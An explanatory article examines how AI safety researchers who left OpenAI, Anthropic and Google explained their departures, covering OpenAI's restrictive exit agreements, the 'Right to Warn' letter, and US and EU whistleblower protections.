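# Should safety researchers who leave AI labs publicly give specific reasons for quitting?

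## What did the researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 say about why?

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems under human control and prevent them from doing serious harm. Many work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outsiders see little of what goes on inside these companies, so when a safety researcher resigns, people want to know whether the lab did something to cause it. Some researchers have posted a brief thank-you and said little more, while others have described particular decisions, in a few cases under oath. The disagreement over how much they should tell the public dates mainly from 2024, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lost a large part of its safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated in an interview with Fortune (2024) that nearly half of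 the people there who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August of that year.

The best-known researchers to leave came from the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where "compute" means processing power. About 25 people remained on the team when the company disbanded it in May 2024, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024).

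In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid in his communications". Sutskever, then a director, voted to fire him. The staff revolted, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever and several other directors left the board.

OpenAI's exit paperwork contained two promises that limited what a leaver could say. One was a confidentiality agreement, which bars the signer from revealing a company's non-public information but not from criticising the company. The other was a non-disparagement agreement, which bars all criticism of the company, even if it is true or based on public facts. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who exposed the paperwork in May 2024, pointed out that a former employee could break the second promise by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest public research paper was low-quality. A leaver's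 silence in this period is therefore poor evidence that the leaver was content.

The departing researchers' explanations can be sorted into four levels, based on how much an outsider can do with them rather than how alarming they are. Silence means giving no reason, even in a warm farewell. A general warning is a statement that AI or a lab is dangerous, without a description of what the lab did. A stated reason is the researcher's own account of why they left, and it may accuse nobody. A specific allegation is a claim about a named decision, event or practice that others could check.

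### The first departures

William Saunders, a researcher on the Superalignment team, resigned on 15 February 2024. He mentioned his resignation on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, and described some of his work. When someone asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment". He later testified before the US Senate. In *OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi counted seven safety researchers, including Saunders, who had left within six months. Another of the seven, Ryan Lowe, said little beyond having "a few projects in the oven".

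Kokotajlo left in April and wrote that he had quit "due to losing confidence" that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can). He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". He had given up his vested equity, the stake in the company he had already earned, to avoid signing a non-disparagement agreement. His accusation was serious, but he named no event behind the loss of trust, so readers could only decide whether to believe him. Lawfare noted that his words were close to the board's complaint of the previous November, which was also about trust in Altman.

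Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May. He called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and expressed confidence that its AGI would be "both safe and beneficial" under Altman and other leaders he named. The only reason he gave for leaving was "a project that is very personally meaningful to me", which turned out to be a rival lab, Safe Superintelligence.

Lawyers later questioned Sutskever under oath in Musk v. OpenAI, in which Elon Musk, another cofounder, accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots. CTech reported that Sutskever acknowledged in an October 2025 deposition that in 2023 he had written memos accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", recommended firing him, and sent the documents to the independent directors by disappearing email because he feared a leak. At the trial on 11 May 2026, he confirmed that he had considered removing Altman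 for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Sutskever had therefore privately pressed for Altman's dismissal about six months before publicly endorsing his leadership in May 2024.

Sutskever has not said that he left because of the lying. When a lawyer asked him about this directly in the deposition, he answered that he had "a big new vision" which "felt more suitable for a new company". He also conceded that much of the material in his memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked it with several of the people it concerned. In court he described the Superalignment team's work as the most important at OpenAI "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He still held a stake in OpenAI worth about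 $7 billion. His sworn testimony is good evidence of what he thought of Altman in 2023, but it adds almost nothing to what he said in his farewell about why he left in 2024.

### Leike's thread

Leike's first announcement, hours after Sutskever's, said only "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). Some readers immediately took its lack of courtesies as a sign of something dire. Arthur Breitman, in a reaction that thezvi collected, guessed with low confidence that priorities had shifted and that safety teams were "not getting headcount or GPU" (the chips that AI runs on). Three days later, on 17 May, Leike posted a thread on X that supported much of this guess.

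He said he left because he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities "for quite some time, until we finally reached a breaking point". He thought the company should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, preparedness, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and societal impact. He was "concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there". These are judgements that an outsider couldn't assess without knowing how OpenAI divided its effort.

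Leike was more concrete about computing power. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He did not mention the 20% pledge, but four days after his thread, Kahn reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all said it never received anything close to 20%. Researchers could apply for extra capacity between quarterly budget rounds, but these sources said the leadership routinely turned the team down.

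Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike and said the shortage had worsened after the fight over Altman, when Sutskever stopped working at the company and the team lost the one member with enough standing to argue for its share. But another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. One source said nobody had told the team whether OpenAI's pledge meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the pledge when it disbanded the team, but disbanding the team meant it would never receive the chips. According to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, the team actually got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

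In the thread's most quoted line, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He didn't name a product that had gone out too early or a process that anyone had skipped. The blogger thezvi presumed that he meant GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released the day before Leike resigned. Leike didn't mention Altman either. The thread gives a reason for his leaving but makes only one checkable claim, which reporters were able to investigate further.

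Altman replied that "he's right we have a lot more to do" and promised a longer answer, which he gave in a joint statement with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. They credited OpenAI with raising awareness of AGI's risks, releasing GPT-4 safely and adopting a Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling catastrophic risks. They wrote that OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step", and that it would be acceptable to delay releases to meet its safety bar. They did not dispute or explain the shortage of computing power, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

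### Aschenbrenner's account of his firing

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, also of the Superalignment team, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information. In June he told his side to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, the story began with an internal memo in which he called the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing key algorithmic secrets or model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. He said most of the colleagues and leaders who saw the memo told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, after what he described as a major security incident at OpenAI, he sent it to a couple of board members.

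The board then "hassled leadership about security", as he put it, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning. Futurism reported from the same interview that the department had called the memo, which warned of theft by the Chinese Communist Party, "racist" and "unconstructive".

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner some months later over a different document. He had written about the safety and security measures needed on the path to AGI and sent the document to three outside researchers for comments. "That's the leak," he told Patel, as quoted by NDTV. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He replied that the company had already published a similar timeline, that he had removed anything sensitive, and that sharing such drafts was normal there at the time. Before the firing, he said, a lawyer asked about his views on AI progress and government involvement,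 what he had done during the board crisis, and whether he and the Superalignment team "were loyal to the company". He was one of the few employees who had not signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return.

According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI said he had passed sensitive information to outsiders. He agrees that he shared the document but denies that it held any secrets. The larger disagreement is about motive. He said the company told him outright that the security memo was why he was being fired and not just warned. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment, so its side of these conversations comes from Aschenbrenner, who has an obvious interest in how they sound. Still, his is the most specific account that anyone in the 2024 group gave of their own exit. An investigator with access to OpenAI's files could settle a good part of it by checking whether the warning letter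 and the memo to directors exist.

### The longer explanations of late 2024

The people who left towards the end of the year wrote more but weren't much more specific. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI's executives and board on their readiness for AGI, resigned in October after more than six years. He explained in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he could no longer publish on all the topics that mattered to him, that he wanted to be less biased and to look less biased, and that he had done much of what he had set out to do. None of these reasons is an accusation, and he thought some limits on publishing were reasonable for a company. He had helped to write OpenAI's own, "but for me the constraints have become too much".

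The same post also says, more gravely, that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". Brundage did not give this as a reason for leaving. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute it, and that being unready now is different from being off course. He advised most people with the chance to work at OpenAI to take it. He later criticized the company more harshly on his blog, and some readers have treated that criticism as the real reason he left. They may be right, but that is an inference. In the week of the post, Fortune (2024) covered his departure alongside that of Suchir Balaji, a researcher who had left in August and taken an allegation about copyright to the New York Times. Balaji's complaint was much more specific than any Brundage made.

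Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance under Brundage, left three weeks after him. "There was no single main driver of my decision," he told colleagues in a message that DatacenterDynamics quoted. He had "a lot of unanswered questions about the events of the last twelve months" that had made it harder to trust that his work would benefit the world. He did not list the questions, but the twelve months began with Altman's firing. He also wrote that he had "really enjoyed" his time there, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. People who follow the field closely have since disagreed online about whether OpenAI's safety policies influenced his decision at all. One former employee in that discussion said that untrustworthy leadership, but not bad safety policies, had been a significant factor in leaving. Most coverage of the departures misses this distinction.

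Rosie Campbell left soon afterwards, citing Brundage's exit and the break-up of the AGI Readiness team. She also told colleagues she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year", but Futurism could not establish which shifts she meant.

Steven Adler left OpenAI in mid-November 2024 after four years of safety work there, but did not announce it until late January 2025. He said he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". In passages quoted by OODA Loop, he called a race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" and wrote that "no lab has a solution to AI alignment today". His warning was about all labs, and he described nothing that OpenAI had done. NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Resigns Citing Fear Of AI's Rapid Development* presented the fear as his reason for resigning, but Adler's post mentioned both without saying that one led to the other.

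## What kept leavers from saying more, and what protects them now?

Until May 2024, anyone who left OpenAI and then criticised it risked losing most of what the company had paid them. Staff typically received most of their pay as equity that vested over time, and they thought of vested equity as wages already paid. But because OpenAI was a private company, they could sell it only when the company arranged a tender offer. OpenAI's exit papers put both the equity and the chance to sell it at risk.

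### How the exit papers worked

The threat began in documents that few employees had reason to study, the incorporation papers of the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity. Vox reported on 22 May 2024 that under these papers, leavers would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A general release is usually a promise not to sue a former employer over past grievances. The papers also let OpenAI reduce to zero the holdings of anyone it dismissed, and gave it complete discretion over who could take part in tender offers.

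On leaving, an employee received the release and a letter repeating the 60-day condition. Besides covering lawsuits, the release banned the signer for life from criticising OpenAI, and acknowledging that the agreement existed would also break it, as Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024). In exchange, the signer kept equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, later told Patel that the warning about equity was near the top and the promise not to criticise came a couple of pages later. Some of his friends had signed on their last day without reading that far.

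OpenAI also rushed people to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, it gave departing employees seven days, though its own documents allowed 60. When one of the two asked for two more weeks, a representative answered that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity" and that the company was doing things by the book. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

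Another leaver turned down the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped mentioning cancellation and told him that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". This was nearly as bad as cancellation, because his shares were unlisted and he might never be able to sell them. OpenAI could also still have said, truthfully, that it had never clawed back anyone's vested equity.

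Altman made that statement on 18 May, the day after Piper's first report. He apologised for the provision for cancelling equity and wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier.

The signatures are hard to reconcile with this. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed a separation letter that set out the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman's signature appears three times on the last page of the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer.

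The signed documents establish that Altman approved the power to cancel equity, but not that he read the clauses or remembered them a year later. Chief executives sign many documents, but these clauses were unusual enough that a lawyer would be expected to point them out. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman "had directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement", according to Fortune (2025). Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and filed the declaration in support of a brief in Musk's lawsuit.

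### What Kokotajlo risked

Kokotajlo estimated that the equity he was giving up made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, and TIME valued it at about $2 million. On those figures, the family would have had roughly $350,000 left out of about $2.35 million. Both estimates are rough because the units had no published market price.

He wanted to keep the right to criticise OpenAI later, although he had no particular disclosure planned and wasn't yet sure what he would say. Friends gave him a strong argument for signing, which was that he could publish his criticism anyway because the company wouldn't dare to sue. He told Patel that he imagined many others had accepted that argument. He also didn't know whether such terms were standard, and he was afraid of breaking the law by accident. But the extra money seemed less important to him because he expected AI to transform the world by about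 the end of the decade, and after two years on an OpenAI salary his family was comfortable without it.

Kokotajlo seems to have kept the equity. In a memo to former staff, OpenAI promised that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed. Kokotajlo told Patel that the leap "ended up working out better than I expected", and 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that interviewed him in 2025, described him as having risked the millions rather than lost them. But when he refused, he believed the money was gone. Patel suggested that the threat had been an obvious bluff that any journalist could have exposed, but that is easier to see now. At the time, Kokotajlo expected a small news story and some anger among AI safety people, not a revolt by OpenAI's own employees.

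OpenAI offered Aschenbrenner a more ordinary deal when it fired him. As Kokotajlo understands it, Aschenbrenner had been there for less than a year and had no vested equity, and OpenAI offered to let some vest if he signed. He also refused, but he was turning down extra compensation, while Kokotajlo stood to lose pay he had already earned.

### What OpenAI released people from

On 22 May OpenAI announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement the company also promises not to criticise the leaver. People with enough standing to negotiate their own terms are the most likely to have one, and they are often the people the public most wants to hear from. Piper wrote in an online discussion that Sutskever's agreement was mutual and that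 those of Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had come from OpenAI, probably were too. If Piper is right, Sutskever may still be unable to volunteer criticism of OpenAI, though such a contract could not excuse him from answering questions under oath.

Outsiders could not easily tell whom the release covered. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, pointed out that few people had publicly confirmed being free, and that anyone still bound might be forbidden to mention it. It proposed that former employees who were free say so publicly, so that readers could draw conclusions about the rest. Piper was less worried. About half a dozen former employees whom Piper had interviewed beforehand all reported being released, and many others later confirmed that they had been too. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get the email but could get a release by asking.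 One former employee who had received the email gave more ordinary reasons for the silence, saying that most people don't want to be part of a controversy or attack an old employer.

The promise about equity also left a gap. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but that didn't address what they say about the company. Saunders complained in June that OpenAI still hadn't ruled out excluding its critics from sales. Later that month, OpenAI announced that current and former staff could sell on the same terms.

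Confidentiality agreements remained in force. Kokotajlo had signed one on joining, and it still bound him after he refused to sign the exit papers. These agreements restrict specific allegations more than anything else a leaver might want to publish. Someone free of a non-disparagement agreement can call a lab reckless, but they would usually have to reveal non-public information to describe the meeting at which managers overruled a safety test. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders gave the example of a company whose staff openly tell each other that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee could not repeat this outside the company, although it would teach a competitor nothing about how the technology works.

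### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded with a stronger emphasis on safety, then faced questions about its own contracts. Sam McCandlish, one of its cofounders, answered them on LessWrong in July 2024. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement clauses to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had been removing them since 1 June, that anyone who had signed one could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

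Severance is normally extra money, so a leaver who rejects the deal is no poorer than before. That makes Anthropic's terms much milder than OpenAI's. But McCandlish also expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left for Google DeepMind, objected to that word because his own agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or its terms. Anthropic has since released him from it. While such a clause holds, the public doesn't know to discount the signer's praise or silence. In October 2024 Anthropic committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from publicly raising safety concerns or from disclosing the clause.

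Leaving early can be expensive even without such a clause. A researcher named Coxon quit Anthropic in 2026 after four months, two months before his first equity would have vested. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He gave up that unvested equity by leaving, but nobody threatened to take back anything he already owned.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

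On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven gave their names, among them Kokotajlo, Saunders and Nanda, and six stayed anonymous. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including all six anonymous signatories, four of whom still worked there. The other two came from Google DeepMind. *A Right to Warn* argues that ordinary whistleblower protection is too narrow for AI because it deals mainly with illegal activity, and no law yet covers many of the risks that worried the signatories. It uses "whistleblowing" to mean reporting danger, as well as wrongdoing, to someone able to act on it.

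They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreement may forbid criticism over risks, and no company may retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. Staff and former staff must have a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies must support open criticism and let people raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
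4. Companies must not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

The fourth goes furthest. The signatories said people should remain free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process exists, and after that should use the process first and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Saunders gave the example of an imaginary employee, Eve, who reports a concern at a company that promises a reply within 30 days. When none comes, she speaks to a reporter and reveals as little confidential material as possible. He thought it would be wrong for Eve to ignore a working process and post an angry thread that gave away intellectual property.

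Much depends on who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. A company would tend to find its own process adequate, and an impatient employee might not wait for it. Saunders acknowledged that these were principles, not laws, and would need more detail in practice. His solution was an outside body with technical expertise that could keep the specifics secret but announce that it had received worrying reports about a company.

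OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Its statement did not adopt the four principles. Jacob Hilton, another signatory, credited the company for dropping non-disparagement but said employees might still fear other retaliation for disclosure, "such as being fired and sued for damages".

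### What the law protects

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, had made them waive their right to whistleblower rewards, and had contained no exception for reporting securities violations. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect OpenAI's contracts and fine the company for each improper one. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process.

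Even a complete victory there would have had a limited effect, because the rule protects someone who reports to the SEC that a company has misled investors, but not a researcher who tells a newspaper that a model is dangerous.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees or bind them by contract to silence. The protection applies when employees have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the state's transparency rules for frontier AI. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons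 of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or an AI escaping its developer's or user's control.

SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect disclosures to the press or on social media. It also covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most safety researchers would probably qualify, but a product engineer who found the same evidence might not. A researcher who resigned over a shortage of computing power, as Leike partly did, would also have trouble showing that the shortage itself posed a danger large enough for the law to cover.

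The European Union protects some public disclosures. From 2 August 2026, its AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The danger disclosed must amount to a breach, such as a developer of a very capable model failing to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an alarming but lawful decision is not covered. People may report inside the company or to an authority, and in November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for such reports.

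Under the Directive, a person may go public if they have reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months. They may go public at once if they reasonably believe the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or have little chance of success. This is close to what the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for. The Directive also covers former employees, and no contract can waive its protections. However, it works through the national laws of EU countries, so a researcher employed in San Francisco can't safely assume it applies.

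No equivalent federal law exists in the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would cover AI-related breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, and failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The last category would cover conduct that is dangerous but legal. Aschenbrenner's memo about weak security is close to the kind of report the bill is meant to protect. The bill would protect staff who report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people with authority inside the company, but it would not protect public statements. In 2026, supporters tried to attach the protections to the annual defence bill, which was still before Congress at the start of December.

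Kokotajlo would welcome even a law that only made it plainly legal to take a warning to the government. He told Patel that this would lead some people to come forward, even without protection from retaliation. This is believable, since he feared breaking the law himself when he left. Such a law would help people who want to alert the authorities, but a leaver who wants to explain a resignation to the public would still have to work out, probably with a lawyer, which facts the confidentiality agreement covers.

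### The labs' own policies

Inside the companies, protection depends largely on internal rules that outsiders often can't read. In 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders with concerns, began a campaign to get frontier labs to publish their whistleblowing policies and evidence of how well they work. Published policies let prospective employees compare labs before joining and let outsiders check whether reports go to someone independent of the managers they concern, which Saunders considered essential.

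OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in 2024, after the scandal over its exit papers, and was still the only frontier lab to have released one in full when the campaign began. SB 53 has since required large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to officers and directors. It doesn't require developers to publish their full whistleblowing policies.

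## What happened when insiders did explain themselves?

Several insiders gave detailed public accounts before most of these protections existed. In the earliest well-known cases, at Google, the researchers had not chosen to leave.

### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led a Google team that studied the social harms of AI. In 2020 they and several coauthors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which argued that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, use a great deal of energy, absorb biases from their training text and produce fluent language without understanding it. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had objected to, and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if Google would not tell her. On 2 December Google told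 her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. She maintains that she never resigned and that Google fired her.

Gebru named a paper, a demand and an exchange of emails in her account, so Google had to address specific facts. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant recent work and that the team had submitted it one day before the deadline rather than the required two weeks before. Colleagues replied that Google often approved papers with much less than two weeks' notice. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a protest letter. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the distrust that Gebru's departure had caused but did not call it a firing.

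Mitchell then used a script to search her own work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her a month later, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Anyone who wants to make a checkable claim about an employer faces a similar problem, because the evidence is usually in files the employer forbids them to take.

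Google promised new procedures for sensitive departures and for reviewing research papers, but it did not publish the findings of its inquiry into Gebru's exit. The paper she co-wrote appeared in March 2021 and became one of the best-known critiques of language models, partly because Google had tried to keep its name off it. Gebru founded an independent research institute later that year.

### The OpenAI board and Helen Toner

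The directors who fired Altman in November 2023 had far more power than any employee, but they explained themselves much less. In their public statement, they accused him of not being "consistently candid" but gave no example. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft and complaining that the board had produced no written evidence despite repeated requests. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and one of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, lost her seat when he returned.

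Toner gave examples on *The TED AI Show* podcast in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said that after she coauthored a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. She also said that two executives had brought the board screenshots to support their own complaints about him.

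Bret Taylor, OpenAI's new chairman, replied that the company was disappointed to see Toner revisit the matter. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. A breakdown of trust is compatible with most of what Toner described. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't see how WilmerHale assessed each incident. Altman, who kept his job, said he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events.

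Toner explained that the directors had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. That explains their secrecy before the vote, but not why they said so little afterward. The staff had taken Altman's side long before she gave the details.

### Saunders's testimony

Seven months after answering "no comment" when asked why he left OpenAI, Saunders told a Senate judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024 that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get round its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. An auditor with the company's records could check this. The claim also fits Aschenbrenner's complaint about security, although the two had worked on the same team and may have been describing some of the same problems. Saunders's other main claims were forecasts.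 He thought AGI might arrive in as little as three years and doubted that OpenAI would be ready.

Toner and Mitchell testified at the same hearing as Saunders. There is no public sign that OpenAI retaliated against him. The day before the hearing, OpenAI announced that its board's safety committee would become independent of Altman and could delay a release. Saunders's testimony can't have prompted that change, though the company may have known the hearing was coming. Grassley's whistleblower bill, introduced eight months after the hearing, would cover reports like Saunders's.

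### Former staff against the restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would have given up control. On 11 April 2025 twelve former employees asked the court in Musk v. OpenAI to accept a brief opposing the plan. They included Kokotajlo, Saunders, Hilton and Markov, as well as Adler, Campbell and Ngo, who had said little about OpenAI's conduct when they left. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the company's mission and that its leaders had used the promise of that control to recruit and keep staff. Much of their evidence came from public documents such as OpenAI's charter, so their confidentiality agreements were little obstacle. But those who had signed non-disparagement agreements probably could not have joined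 if OpenAI had not released them the year before.

Later that month about ten former employees signed an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, with other academics and campaigners and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who had left Google in 2023. They addressed it to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states and could block the plan. The letter listed the safeguards the public would lose, including the nonprofit's control and the cap on investors' profits.

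OpenAI first replied that its nonprofit would continue to exist and that its mission would stay the same. On 5 May it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Taylor said the board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit held about 26% of the company and the power to appoint its directors. The nonprofit's safety committee could halt releases, and on safety questions the company's directors had to consider only the mission, but the restructuring removed the profit cap.

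No other group of former employees has seen a lab concede so much on the point they were arguing. They were only partly responsible, because Musk was suing over the same question, a wide coalition of charities opposed the restructuring, and the attorneys general were already examining it. The former staff added first-hand evidence of what OpenAI had promised its employees, and they took it to officials who could act on it. OpenAI later subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring, seeking links to Musk, and some of them called the subpoenas intimidation.

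### Sharma and Hitzig

Two researchers resigned in the same week of February 2026 and explained themselves very differently. Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, which worked on defences against misuse, since it formed in early 2025. He posted a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril" from interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics" in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*.

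Sharma came closest to an accusation when he wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He added that he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society, and he did not describe a case at Anthropic. The same month, the company abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Readers cannot tell from the letter whether Sharma had that in mind, and there is no sign that the letter changed anything at Anthropic.

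Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote in a New York Times essay that she had quit over advertising in ChatGPT, whose users had given it an "archive of human candor" about their health, relationships and work. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig thought those promises would not last because the company was building a business that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules", as quoted in Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. Outsiders can see the ads and watch whether OpenAI keeps its promises. Hitzig was more tentative about present harm, writing that the erosion of OpenAI's principles "may already be underway". OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News's request for comment for *AI safety shake-up*.

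### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. His job was to make models more capable, and he was not a safety researcher. He had done this work for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He announced his resignation in a tweet, his first according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

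In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quoted the researcher's verdict on OpenAI and Anthropic: "Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that improves itself and is far more capable than people, and of "gambling with our lives". He said OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed any rival would be less careful.

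Coxon told Axios the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His post gave a general warning and a reason for leaving but made no specific allegation, which some critics held against him. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, called for Anthropic to pause its stock market listing until someone had investigated "the claims of the whistleblower", even though Coxon had named no event to investigate.

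Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first equity there would have vested, but he still owned equity in OpenAI. Since he accused both companies and wanted the whole industry to change course, it is hard to see how he stood to profit. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought he was sincere and objected that people in several camps were scapegoating him over personal details and the data attached to his account.

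Anthropic did not respond as a company at first. A spokesperson later told CNBC that the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and was building some of the industry's strongest safeguards, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

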